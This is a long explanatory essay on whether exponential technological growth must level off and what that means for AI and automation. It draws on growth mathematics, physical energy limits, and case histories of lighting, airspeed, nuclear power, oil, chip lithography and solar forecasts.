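# Does exponential growth in technology always reach a limit, and does that apply to automation?

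## What does it mean to say that exponential growth must end?

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period, so the quantity doubles in a fixed time. Bacteria in fresh broth and money at compound interest grow this way, and the number of transistors on a computer chip did for decades. When someone extends such a trend into the future, the usual reply is that no exponential lasts. On this view, growth runs into a limit and levels off, following an S-curve that starts out nearly exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. People often find this reassuring when the subject is artificial intelligence (AI) and automation, the transfer of tasks from human labour to machines. If every curve flattens, they reason, machine capability will flatten too, perhaps well before machines can do most of the work that people do now.

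Hardly anybody disputes the premise. Plenty of people dispute the conclusion, and a little mathematics helps to show where the two come apart.

### Three kinds of growth

The main growth curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity gets bigger. *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017) describes them with one formula, in which the growth rate equals a + bS and S is the size. If b is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If b is negative, the rate falls with size, which gives an S-curve. If b is positive, the rate rises with size and growth is faster than exponential.

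Write x for the quantity and dx/dt for the speed at which it changes. Exponential growth obeys

dx/dt = rx

where r is the constant growth rate. From a starting value x₀ the quantity follows x = x₀e^(rt), and it doubles every (ln 2)/r years. Bartlett, in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), gives the handy version: divide 70 by the percentage rate. Growth of 7 per cent a year doubles a quantity in ten years. On an ordinary plot the line creeps along the bottom and then sweeps upward, and the place where it seems to take off depends only on how someone has scaled the axis. On a logarithmic plot, where equal distances up the page stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100), the same growth is a straight line.

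Logistic growth, the standard S-curve, adds a brake:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

Here K is the ceiling. When x is 1 per cent of K, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling, the inflection point, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half and the yearly gains are at their largest. After that the gains shrink. The curve is S-shaped on an ordinary plot, but on a logarithmic plot it is a straight line that bends towards the horizontal. The early stretch is so close to an exponential that it reveals little about K, which makes ceilings hard to estimate in advance.

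Hyperbolic growth goes the other way:

dx/dt = ax^(1+k), with a and k above zero

The percentage growth rate is now ax^k, so it rises as the quantity grows. If k = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, for example 100 years, then 50, then 25. However many doublings there are, their total time never exceeds 200 years, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. On an ordinary plot this looks like a steeper exponential, but on a logarithmic plot the line bends upward instead of staying straight.

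Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found this upward bend in world population from the year 0 to about 1970. The population took more than 1,600 years to grow from 300 million to 600 million, 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 years to grow from two billion to four. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a curve to such figures that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, recounts that they evidently meant this as a joke, and that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman's own model of world economic output since 10,000 BCE fits the record well and goes to infinity around 2047. He doesn't believe that date either, and calls it a paradox that a model can describe the past well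 and yet predict an impossible future. Johansen and Sornette interpret such infinities as a sign of a coming change of regime.

A hyperbolic formula breaks down at a date set by the formula itself, whereas an exponential formula gives a finite value for every year. So if exponential growth has to end, the reason must lie in the thing that is growing.

### The argument from finiteness

People usually argue that exponential growth must end because the world is finite. A planet has limited room, matter and energy, and anything that grows exponentially and uses them in proportion to its size will eventually use up any fixed supply, sooner than most people expect.

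The physicist Thomas Murphy worked this out for energy in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). World energy use has grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year over the past century. Murphy uses 2.3 per cent to keep the sums easy, since a quantity growing at that rate increases tenfold every hundred years. If the trend continued, energy use would rise from about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) today to roughly 100 terawatts in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. In just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that falls on Earth. It would exceed the whole output of the Sun in 1,300 years and that of every star in the Milky Way in 2,400 years, though light takes at least 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

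A better power source would not help, because nearly all the energy that people use on Earth ends up as heat, and the planet sheds heat by radiating it to space. A warmer body radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Murphy therefore adds civilization's waste heat to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, sets the total equal to what Earth radiates, and solves for the temperature. Waste heat is now about a ten-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. If energy use grows tenfold a century, waste heat will equal absorbed sunlight in about four centuries, and the surface will reach the boiling point of water soon after. Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), an earlier version of the argument, started from the typical growth in American energy use since 1650, 2.9 per cent a year, and also gave a limit of a few hundred years.

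Murphy uses this extrapolation to show how absurd it is to extend growth rates blindly, not as a forecast. He expects energy growth to stop much sooner for other reasons. The fossil fuels that made most of the growth possible are being depleted, few people expect population to keep rising for centuries, and the growth rate of energy use already seems to have fallen over the last fifty years.

The date changes little under different assumptions about the physics. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) replaced Murphy's boiling point with the runaway greenhouse effect, the warming that would certainly make Earth uninhabitable. Estimates of the extra heat needed to trigger it differ between climate models, from 10 per cent of present sunlight in some to more than 21 per cent in others. Abbot and Malani got about 300 years with either figure.

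The date is much more sensitive to changes in the growth rate. Abbot and Malani split the growth of energy use between 1965 and 2020 into three parts: population grew 1.54 per cent a year, income per head 1.73 per cent, and the output from each unit of energy 1.2 per cent. The first two raise energy use and the third lowers it, which leaves growth of 2.07 per cent a year. If population stops growing, as the main forecasts project within decades, energy use grows at 0.53 per cent a year and the deadline moves out to between 1,500 and 2,000 years. If income growth also slows to 1.2 per cent, energy use stops growing and there is no deadline. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) modelled Earth-like planets in general and found that growth of around 1 per cent a year ends habitable conditions within about a thousand years.

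Physics rules out energy use on Earth growing by 2.3 per cent a year for another millennium, but growth could still stop next decade or continue for centuries.

### "Some day" and "soon"

People use "every exponential ends" to mean either the weak claim that growth ends at some point or the strong claim that it ends soon, or below a level that matters. Finiteness is a good argument for the weak claim, but people tend to then assume the strong one without further argument.

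The weak claim is that some ceiling K exists. The strong claim is that K is below a level L that people care about, or that growth will flatten before a particular date. We can know that K exists without knowing whether it is above or below L. Every child stops growing, but this is no reason to expect a particular child to stay shorter than her mother. In Murphy's case, waste heat would match sunlight when energy use reached about ten thousand times its present level. That limit is no reason to think energy use can't grow tenfold, since it would still leave room for another factor of a thousand.

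Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes this complaint about AI ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). The essay grants that all exponentials eventually bend, but denies that this tells us whether AI will reach a given level. It argues that anyone who names a level AI will never reach should either produce a model of what stops the growth or explain why an early stop is the sensible default. That seems right, but someone who says the trend *will* reach the level is also making a claim about where the ceiling is, and should give reasons for it.

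*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on an online forum, is a useful example because its author tries to show where the limit lies as well as that one exists. The essay starts with bacteria that grow until they reach the side of their dish. It concedes that a limit would come too late if it took hold only after AI had used up the resources of the universe, so the author adds the premise that the limits will bind at about the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". The author's reasons are that chips are improving more slowly, algorithms can only get so efficient, written text runs out, experiments take real time, and complex systems such as the weather are hard to predict however clever the predictor.

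These are the right sort of reasons, since each one names a limiting factor. Do they put the ceiling near human level, though? One commenter agreed that AI progress would follow an S-curve and expected it to top out far above human ability. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and computers run much faster, and evolution had to build a brain that could fit through a birth canal. The essay's author and the commenter hold exactly the same view of the weak claim; their whole disagreement is about K. (Even "give or take a magnitude" covers a lot of ground. A machine with a tenth of human knowledge and a machine with ten times as much would make for very different worlds.)

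Physical limits can be close or remote, so each case has to be checked. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion, which leaves little room for improvement, and Murphy points out that light-emitting diodes are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* cites figures from the futurist Anders Sandberg for technologies that are further from their limits. With a difference of 10°C between indoors and outdoors, a perfect heat pump could deliver 30 units of heat per unit of energy, while current ones deliver about four. Crushing rock is only about 1 per cent efficient, so its efficiency could rise about a hundredfold before reaching the physical limit.

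### What a higher ceiling buys

People who stress limits have a stronger argument than finiteness. Bartlett imagines bacteria that divide every minute. One bacterium goes into a bottle at 11:00, and the bottle is full at noon. At 11:55 it is still 97 per cent empty, so the coming shortage would be easy to miss, and at 11:59 it is half full. If the bacteria discover three more bottles at 11:59, quadrupling their space, all four bottles are full by 12:02.

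A ceiling four times higher allows two more doublings. In general, a ceiling F times higher allows log₂F more doublings, so one ten times higher allows about 3.3. If the quantity doubles every four months, it reaches that higher ceiling about 13 months later.

| Ceiling higher by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if doubling takes 4 months | Delay if doubling takes 2 years | Delay if doubling takes 30 years |
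|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 7 years | 100 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 years | 20 years | 300 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 10 years | 60 years | 900 years |

The right-hand column is Murphy's energy case. Moving industry into space would avoid the waste-heat problem, as Abbot and Malani mention. But going from the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's entire output raises the ceiling more than a billionfold, which allows only about nine more centuries of growth at 2.3 per cent a year. The delay is much the same whether growth stops abruptly or slows gradually. On a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, K, raising K tenfold delays the inflection point by 3.3 doubling times, just as it delays an abrupt stop.

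This matters for predicting when fast growth must stop. If growth is tenfold a year, a limit ten times higher than pessimists thought would be reached only one year later.

If a quantity doubles every four months, a ceiling ten times higher delays the end of its growth by only 13 months. That is much less comforting to anyone who hopes that the growth will stop at a harmless level, because it stops ten times higher. If the level that matters is a thousand times the present one, the quantity gets there in 40 months unless it reaches a ceiling first. People often claim both that growth will end soon and that it will end too low to matter, but rapid growth makes only the first claim easier to defend.

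The bottle analogy is also harder to apply when nobody knows the bottle's size. In *The AI Bottle*, Toback supposes that AI is at 11:55, with most of the bottle still empty and only a few doublings to go. But Bartlett could tell the time because he had chosen the size of the bottle. At 11:20 it already holds a million bacteria and is about a trillionth full. An observer inside who didn't know its size would see much the same thing at 11:20 as at 11:55, a population that has doubled every minute so far. Toback's argument also switches between two different quantities. It begins with the computing power used to train AI models, which it says doubles every 3.4 months (a figure from a 2018 OpenAI analysis), and ends with "intelligence" filling the bottle.

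### Growth of what?

Arguments about whether AI will level off mix up at least four things. Capability is what AI systems can do. Inputs are the computing power, energy, chips, data and money that go into building and running them. Adoption is the share of possible users who use the technology, or of possible tasks it is used for. Economic output is the value of everything the economy produces.

Adoption, inputs and capability can each follow a different curve. Adoption can't exceed 100 per cent, so it has to flatten, even if the technology is still improving. Inputs are measured in units such as watts, chips and dollars, so someone can at least try to calculate their ceilings, as Murphy did, although how close AI is to any of them is a separate question. Capability has no natural unit. A test score stops at 100 per cent even if the ability behind it keeps growing, whereas the length of task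 that a machine can complete has no built-in maximum.

One quantity can also grow exponentially while another that depends on it grows much more slowly. For example, *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* claims that AI models need exponentially more data for steady gains in performance. The essay then moves from inputs (chips and data) to capability (knowledge), and then to the power an AI could exercise in an unpredictable world. Each of these steps needs its own argument, because a shortage of inputs might limit an AI's power, or better algorithms might make up for the shortage.

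Murphy's paper shows how much argument such a step can need. Its title is about economic growth, but its heat calculation is about energy. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year, of which roughly 2 points came from using more energy and 1 from using less energy per dollar. To test whether output could keep growing after energy use stopped growing, Murphy supposes that it does, rising tenfold a century in an economy where half of all activity is initially physical. The physical part falls to 5 per cent of the economy after 100 years and half a per cent after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost next to nothing. He finds this ludicrous, because people can't live without these things, and one rich person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

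Abbot and Malani reply that output is measured in money rather than material. A taller building gets more housing out of the same square metre of land, and television lets far more people watch a basketball game than could fit around the court. They also find that economies can shift away from whatever resource runs short. In their fuller model, plausible assumptions about population and innovation lead either to a heat limit within a few hundred years or to none that ever constrains growth. Both sides accept that energy use on Earth has a ceiling. They disagree about whether output therefore has one too, and knowing the exact energy ceiling would not necessarily settle that.

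## Which technologies levelled off, and what stopped them?

Waste heat would stop the growth of energy use on Earth centuries from now, but most growth ends much sooner and for more ordinary reasons. Lighting, airspeed, nuclear power and American oil production all grew quickly and then levelled off. We can learn from these four famous cases what stops technologies from growing, but not how often they level off.

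The limits fall into four groups. Physical limits follow from the laws of nature. Resource limits come from a fixed stock, such as the oil in the ground. Economic limits arise when people could go further but nobody wants to pay for it. Political limits arise when a government forbids the next step or stops supporting it. The groups overlap, since a safety rule can make a project too expensive and a high oil price can make a poor oilfield worth drilling.

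### Lighting

A lumen measures light by how bright it looks to the human eye, so engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt of power. The eye is most sensitive to green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres (billionths of a metre). By definition, one watt of that light carries 683 lumens, as Do the Math explains, so no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt.

A lamp that reached 683 lumens per watt would make everything look green. White light also needs red and blue, which the eye registers less well, so the limit for white light is lower. The US National Academies put it at 408 lumens per watt for light that shows colours well. IEEE Spectrum, in *Our Best Lamps Still Can't Equal the Luminosity of the Sun*, gives about 300 for bright white light-emitting diodes (LEDs). The limit depends on how white the light has to be and how the lamp makes it.

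The first five rows below come from *lighting costs near nothing now*, where HumanProgress lists efficiencies that the economist William Nordhaus calculated in 1996. The 1996 figure for LEDs comes from *By the numbers*, a post on an online lighting forum, and the last row comes from the National Academies.

| Light source | Lumens per watt | Share of the 408 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Open fire | 0.002 | 0.0006% |
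| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 | 0.02% |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | 0.06% |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 0.6% |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 3.5% |
| White LED, 1996 | 5 | 1.2% |
| Later LEDs with good colour | 60 to 188 | 15 to 46% |

The filament bulb also followed an S-curve. Osmium filaments reached 5.5 lumens per watt in 1898, tantalum reached 7 a few years later, and tungsten in a vacuum got to about 10. Filling the bulb with nitrogen and argon raised that to 12, and from 1934 coiling the filament raised it to just over 15 for a large household bulb. After that the ordinary bulb hardly improved for the rest of the century. A filament glows because it is hot, and it gives off mostly invisible infrared. A hotter filament would give more visible light, but tungsten melts at about 3,400°C.

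The efficiency of filament bulbs had levelled off by 1980, but lighting kept improving because of LEDs. LEDs don't need a glowing filament, so the melting point of tungsten doesn't limit them. According to *By the numbers*, white LEDs went from 5 to 150 lumens per watt within about fifteen years of going on sale. Their efficiency doubled about five times in that period, compared with about two and a half times for filament bulbs in the century after 1883.

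Efficiency doubled almost eleven times between the candle and the best LEDs in the table, and it can double only about once more before reaching the overall limit. This is also the clearest case of a limit that people knew beforehand. An international commission standardized the eye's sensitivity curve in 1924, which made it possible to estimate the maximum decades before the first white LED. The estimate would not have helped much with forecasting, though. In 1883 a perfect white lamp would have been more than 150 times as efficient as the best bulb, but nobody could have inferred from this that bulbs would level off at about 4% of the maximum, or that LEDs would then surpass them.

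Products can also be less efficient than engineers can already make them. According to IEEE Spectrum, Philips sold an ordinary household LED bulb in the United States that produced 89 lumens per watt while selling an LED tube in Europe that produced 172. The ceiling applies to light per watt, so people can still use as many lamps as they like.

### Airspeed

Astral Codex Ten uses the airspeed record as an example of a real S-curve in technology. It describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and gave way to the next. The last generation, "ramjets", stopped at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had the economic or regulatory will to build anything better.

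In 1939 a propeller-driven Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h, a record for piston-engined aircraft that stood for thirty years. Engineers already understood that propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound. Jets don't have that problem, and a British Gloster Meteor reached 975 km/h in 1945. By 1965 the American YF-12 had reached 3,331 km/h. Over those twenty years the speed record grew by about 6 per cent a year, doubling roughly every eleven years.

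Then the record nearly stopped rising. On 28 July 1976 the pilot Eldon Joersz flew an SR-71 Blackbird, a close relative of the YF-12, at 3,529.56 km/h, only 6 per cent faster than the YF-12's record. Fifty years later this is still the record for jets.

The engine was not a ramjet, however. A ramjet has no rotating compressor and relies on its forward speed to compress the incoming air. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, the official entry from the world federation that certifies aviation records, lists the flight under turbojets, which use a rotating compressor. FAI's *Adolphus Bledsoe (USA)* does the same for an SR-71 flight the previous day, which averaged 3,367 km/h around a 1,000-kilometre circuit. The mix-up is understandable, because at high speed the SR-71's engine worked partly like a ramjet, sending some of its air around most of the machinery and straight to the afterburner.

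The record's category matters even more than the engine. *SR-71 pilots, crew relive absolute speed record*, by the US Air Force writer Angela Woolen, describes the flight as the absolute record "for jet-powered airplanes". The restriction to jets is essential, because the rocket-powered X-15 had flown more than twice as fast, at 7,274 km/h, in 1967, nine years earlier. A bomber carried the X-15 aloft and dropped it, so it never competed with jets that took off from a runway. Jets could also fly a little faster than their official record. Code One's *Absolute Blackbirds* recounts that several pilots did so in the SR-71 when nobody was officially timing them.

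So what set the ceiling? Physics limits the turbojet, since at more than three times the speed of sound the air arrives so hot that it threatens the engine. But the X-15 had already shown that an aircraft could go much faster with a different engine. The physical limit for level flight is a long way up: at about 28,000 km/h, eight times the SR-71's record, an aircraft would be moving fast enough to stay in orbit. (If the record had gone on doubling every eleven years after 1976, it would have passed that speed around 2010.)

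Regulation partly explains why airliners stopped getting faster. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, which left the Anglo-French Concorde with mainly ocean routes. Concorde carried about a hundred passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, and only two airlines ever bought it. Military aircraft also stopped getting faster, even though the ban didn't apply to them. Air forces funded by rich governments chose not to pay for a successor to the SR-71, partly because satellites could take reconnaissance photographs instead. I think the limit was mainly economic, and regulation made it tighter for passenger aircraft.

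Astral Codex Ten argues that the plateau was predictable, because a smart engineer could have worked out the engine's top speed and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next step. This is plausible for the engineer, but the economist's prediction is easier to make in hindsight, because in the late 1960s the American, British, French and Soviet governments were all paying for supersonic airliners. The American one was meant to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound, but Congress stopped its funding in 1971.

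### Nuclear power

The world's reactors generated roughly 80 terawatt-hours (TWh, billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 1970, 700 in 1980 and 2,000 in 1990. Output grew by about 24 per cent a year in the first decade and 11 per cent in the second. Growth then fell to less than 2 per cent a year, and output reached 2,660 TWh in 2006. It did not exceed that figure until 2024, when it reached 2,667 TWh, according to World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025).

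Nuclear output rose again to 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026). The International Energy Agency puts it at 2,850 TWh but also finds growth of only about 1 per cent, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). Much of the recent rise comes from old reactors. France supplied 40 of the 66 TWh added worldwide in 2024, largely by restarting reactors after long outages.

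A shortage of uranium did not stop nuclear power from growing. The geologist M. King Hubbert calculated in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) that 553 tonnes of uranium could replace all the coal, oil, gas and water power that the United States would use that year. He assumed that breeder reactors, which turn ordinary uranium into usable fuel, would soon be standard. Breeders never became standard, and ordinary reactors need far more uranium, but they have not run out of it. To work out how much uranium a growing industry would tie up, Hubbert drew an illustrative S-curve in which American nuclear capacity first grew by 10 per cent a year and then flattened at 500 million kilowatts. The curve was not a forecast, but it gives an idea of what seemed reasonable at the time. American capacity has stayed at about 100 million kilowatts since around 1990.

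Slower growth in demand for electricity is a better candidate for what stopped nuclear power's growth, though only in some countries. Innovation News Network's *WNA's 2025 Performance Report* puts nuclear power's share of world electricity at about 16 per cent in the mid-1990s and 9 per cent now. Its output rose over that period, so other sources must have supplied a great deal of extra electricity. At its old share, nuclear power would now generate about 4,800 TWh. But demand growth did slow in the countries that had built most of the reactors. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and much more slowly afterwards. Utilities that had ordered reactors expecting the earlier growth to continue found that they didn't need them.

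Cost and regulation are hard to separate. American reactors finished in the late 1980s cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. New safety rules forced builders to change designs halfway through construction, and delays were expensive when interest rates were high. Weak demand and rising costs had already stopped new orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the halt. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the accident. The rules became stricter still after Three Mile Island, and that accident and the one at Chernobyl made it harder to start building again.

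Government policy also mattered a lot. France went on building reactors through the 1980s under a state programme, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. Construction began on nine reactors in 2024, six of them in China. A plateau caused by some physical property of reactors should have appeared in every country at about the same time.

This plateau could still end. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, projects that nuclear capacity could reach 1,457 gigawatts (billion watts) by 2050, more than three times the present level. The projection assumes that governments meet their targets, and more than 550 gigawatts of the total is not yet part of any project, even a proposed one. Reactors now under construction total 82 gigawatts.

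### American oil

Hubbert's 1956 paper is much better known for its forecast about oil. American crude production had grown by 7.9 per cent a year from 1880 to 1930, doubling every 8.7 years, and then grew more slowly. Hubbert, who worked for Shell, wanted to know when production would peak.

Hubbert's method needs only two facts. Production of a finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. If you plot yearly production against time, the area under the curve is the total amount produced, which can't exceed the amount that is recoverable. Hubbert put that total at 150 billion barrels, of which 52.5 billion had already been produced. Since production was still rising and would need a long decline afterwards, he could hardly fit the remaining oil under the curve without a peak at about 1965. He then raised the total by a third, adding 50 billion barrels, as much as eight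 fields the size of East Texas, the giant of its day. As with Bartlett's extra bottles, this made little difference to the timing, delaying the peak by only about five years, to about 1970.

| Year | US crude oil, million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1955 | 6.8 |
| 1965 | 7.8 |
| 1970 | 9.6 |
| 1985 | 9.0 |
| 2008 | 5.0 |
| 2018 | 11.0 |
| 2025 | 13.7 |

The early figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Crude Oil Production and Crude Oil Well Productivity, Selected Years, 1954-2010*. Production peaked in 1970, the year Hubbert's generous estimate had predicted, at 24 per cent above its 1965 level. His main estimate was wrong. New oil from Alaska produced a smaller peak in 1985, but by then output from the 48 contiguous states had dropped by 24 per cent. Output reached its low in 2008, and in 2009 it rose for the first time since 1991, according to the US Department of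 Energy.

Drillers had learned to get oil out of shale and other dense rock by drilling sideways along the layer and then cracking it with high-pressure fluid. EIA's *U.S. crude oil production grew 17% in 2018* (2019) credits these methods with most of the rise that carried output past the 1970 record. In 2025 production was 42 per cent above that record, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) forecasts another small increase this year.

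Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, argues that the forecast never had predictive value. Hubbert had written that production could pass through several peaks, and his paper included Illinois as an example. The state's first oil boom came soon after 1905, when geologists could find oil only from rocks at the surface. A second, much larger boom peaked in 1940, after companies began to search with seismographs. Hubbert nevertheless drew a single peak for the whole country, like the one in his other example, Ohio. But in 2019 Ohio produced more oil than at its peak in the 1890s.

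Deming is right about the single peak, but "no predictive value" goes too far for a forecast that got the date right and was followed by 38 years of mostly falling output. EIA's *How much shale (tight) oil is produced in the United States?* estimates that dense rock supplied 8.3 million barrels a day in 2023, about 64 per cent of the total. Everything else supplied about 4.7 million, slightly less than the whole country produced in 2008. Output of the older kind of oil never recovered, and nearly all the growth came from rock that the methods of 1956 couldn't exploit.

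Hubbert had said that his totals covered only oil that people could extract with present techniques. He knew that techniques would improve, but expected this to soften the decline after the peak without changing its date. For the next ten or fifteen years, which was the period he had in mind, that was correct. His mistake was to treat the total as fixed for much longer. By 2021 the United States had produced 239 billion barrels, 39 billion more than his generous estimate of all the oil it would ever produce. (He did list a separate trillion barrels in American "oil shale", but that is rock whose solid organic matter has to be heated to make oil. The recent boom uses oil that is already liquid.)

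Experts at the time did not agree on the limit either. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes Hubbert's long dispute with Vincent McKelvey of the US Geological Survey, which estimated that the country had up to 590 billion barrels of oil, enough to meet expected demand past the end of the century. Hubbert predicted the date of the peak more accurately than McKelvey, but his estimate of the total supply was less accurate. McKelvey was right that ingenuity would enlarge the supply, though the new methods came too late to prevent decades of declining production.

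The amount of recoverable oil also depends on its price. The EIA reports that companies in the two largest basins of the Permian, the main American oil region, need between 63 and 69 dollars a barrel to break even. Oil averaged 65 dollars in 2025 and 84 dollars in the first eight months of 2026, and the Permian's output is growing in response. If the price fell to 40 dollars and stayed there, companies could profitably recover much less oil from the same rock.

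### How firm is each kind of limit?

Physical limits are the only ones here that never move, but they may apply to one method rather than to the goal itself. The melting point of tungsten limits filament bulbs, and hot intake air limits turbojets. People can get around such limits by finding another method, as they did with LEDs and rockets. Processor clock speeds, which stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, are a similar case. In lighting, the eye's sensitivity also limits the goal itself, to 683 lumens per watt, and no invention will raise that limit. Of the four cases, only lighting has come within a factor of three of a physical limit on its goal.

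Resource limits are less firm than physical ones. The amount of oil in the ground is fixed, but the amount people can extract depends on technique and price, and both can change. Production can also rise and fall as Hubbert's theory predicts even when the resource isn't running out. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe on Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose output followed the predicted curve almost exactly. Plenty of anthracite is still in the ground. Output fell because people wanted less of it, so the limit was economic.

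Economic and political limits can disappear without any new discovery, when prices rise or a government changes its policy. They are also the hardest to forecast from technical knowledge. An engineer in 1970 could have estimated the top speed of a turbojet or the energy in a gram of uranium far more accurately than the price of a reactor in 1985.

A plateau that can reverse may still last a long time. American oil output took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak, nuclear power took 18 years to narrowly pass its 2006 record, and no jet has beaten the SR-71's speed record in half a century. For someone making plans, such a plateau can be effectively permanent. An American who predicted in 1970 that oil output would be lower in forty years would have been right, although output passed the 1970 peak eight years after that.

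## Which predicted limits failed to appear on time?

Hubbert expected American oil production to peak in about 1970, and it did. But growth has continued past many other predicted limits. Four of the best-known cases come from chip-making, solar power, the American population and science. The forecasters all had a reason for expecting growth to slow, so we can check where their reasoning failed.

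### Printing chips with light

Chip makers print circuits by optical lithography. They coat a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, shine light onto it through a patterned mask, and strip away the parts of the coating the light reached. The remaining pattern guides the next step, and one chip may need twenty rounds of this. Smaller circuits run faster and cooler, and more of them fit on a chip, so finer printing did a lot to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors per chip.

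In the late 1960s, the machines that use light to print computer chips made features 10 to 15 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across. From 1977 onwards, experts repeatedly predicted that light would soon reach the smallest feature size it could print. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) used interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to explain why these predictions were wrong.

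The experts started from a standard formula in optics:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens. The number k₁ covers most of the other things that affect sharpness, including the chemistry of the coating. In 1977 experts took k₁ to be about 1 and believed that the aperture couldn't go much above 0.167. Lamps at the time had a wavelength of 436 nanometres (0.436 micrometres), which gave features of 2.6 micrometres. Few people thought that wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be practical, so the predicted limit for light was 1.44 micrometres. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, and the experts expected one of them to take over within a decade.

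The figure of 0.167 looks like a fact about lenses, but it came partly from a working rule. A larger aperture gives a sharper image but a shallower depth of focus, which is the margin by which the wafer can be too high or too low before the image blurs:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ (numerical aperture)²

Manufacturers wanted the depth of focus to be at least three times the size of the smallest feature. Combining the two formulas with k₁ equal to 1 cancels out the wavelength and gives a maximum aperture of 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.167.

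Manufacturers then got much better at controlling focus, and by 1994 the leading ones could work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature itself. By the same algebra, that allows an aperture of 0.5. The machines of the 1970s had also focused light with mirrors, which made a larger aperture very difficult. Machines with glass lenses appeared in 1978, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon soon built lenses with apertures that had seemed impossible. Better coatings and tighter process control cut k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. Later machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture to 1.35.

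| | Assumed limit, 1977 | Best values by 1994 | Deep ultraviolet with water | Extreme ultraviolet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength (nanometres) | 240 | 240 | 193 | 13.5 |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| k₁ | 1.0 | 0.5 | about 0.27 | about 0.32 |
| Smallest feature (nanometres) | 1,440 | 240 | about 38 | about 13 |

Henderson argues that the experts had spent years refining one design and no longer noticed how much they were assuming about lenses, coatings and customers, so they mistook current performance for an absolute limit. The formula itself was correct, and engineers still use it.

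Henderson also points out that belief in a limit can make itself true. IBM spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. If X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians would have seen an S-curve and concluded that the wavelength of light had stopped optical lithography from improving. Old technologies can also improve sharply when they face competition. Henderson cites earlier research on gas lighting, which improved so much in response to electric light that it nearly bankrupted Edison's young company.

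By 1994 the experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected another technology to replace light in three or four years. This prediction also failed, and light went on to print chips of the 14-nanometre generation, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. SemiWiki blames the failure of X-ray lithography mainly on the false belief that light could not get below 0.25 micrometres. "14-nanometre" is the name of the generation, and the closest lines on those chips were about 40 nanometres apart. By then manufacturers were printing the densest layers in two passes, as Semiconductor Digest describes, because the next technology was still in development. *Limits of Lithography* (2001), a Bell Labs paper, gives the economic reason that light lasted so long: improving the existing method had always cost less than replacing it.

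The industry did eventually need a much shorter wavelength, extreme ultraviolet. This light is close enough to X-rays that researchers at first called printing with it soft X-ray lithography. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors. In April 2001, engineers at Sandia, an American national laboratory, showed officials a prototype, which the Fab visualizations' *EUV* describes as an exposed rack of vacuum chambers and mirrors the size of a delivery truck. Chip makers began mass production with extreme ultraviolet in about 2019, and the newest machines can print features of about 8 nanometres. The experts of 1977 were right that wavelength would matter, but the switch came some forty years later, when ordinary ultraviolet was already printing features almost forty times smaller than their limit.

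### Solar power

Every year the International Energy Agency (IEA) sets out possible energy futures in its *World Energy Outlook*. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by Auke Hoekstra that compares the agency's main scenario for solar power with actual installations. In each edition, the agency raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then showed annual installations staying nearly flat from there. The 2017 and 2018 editions showed the world adding roughly 100 gigawatts (GW) a year for the next two decades.

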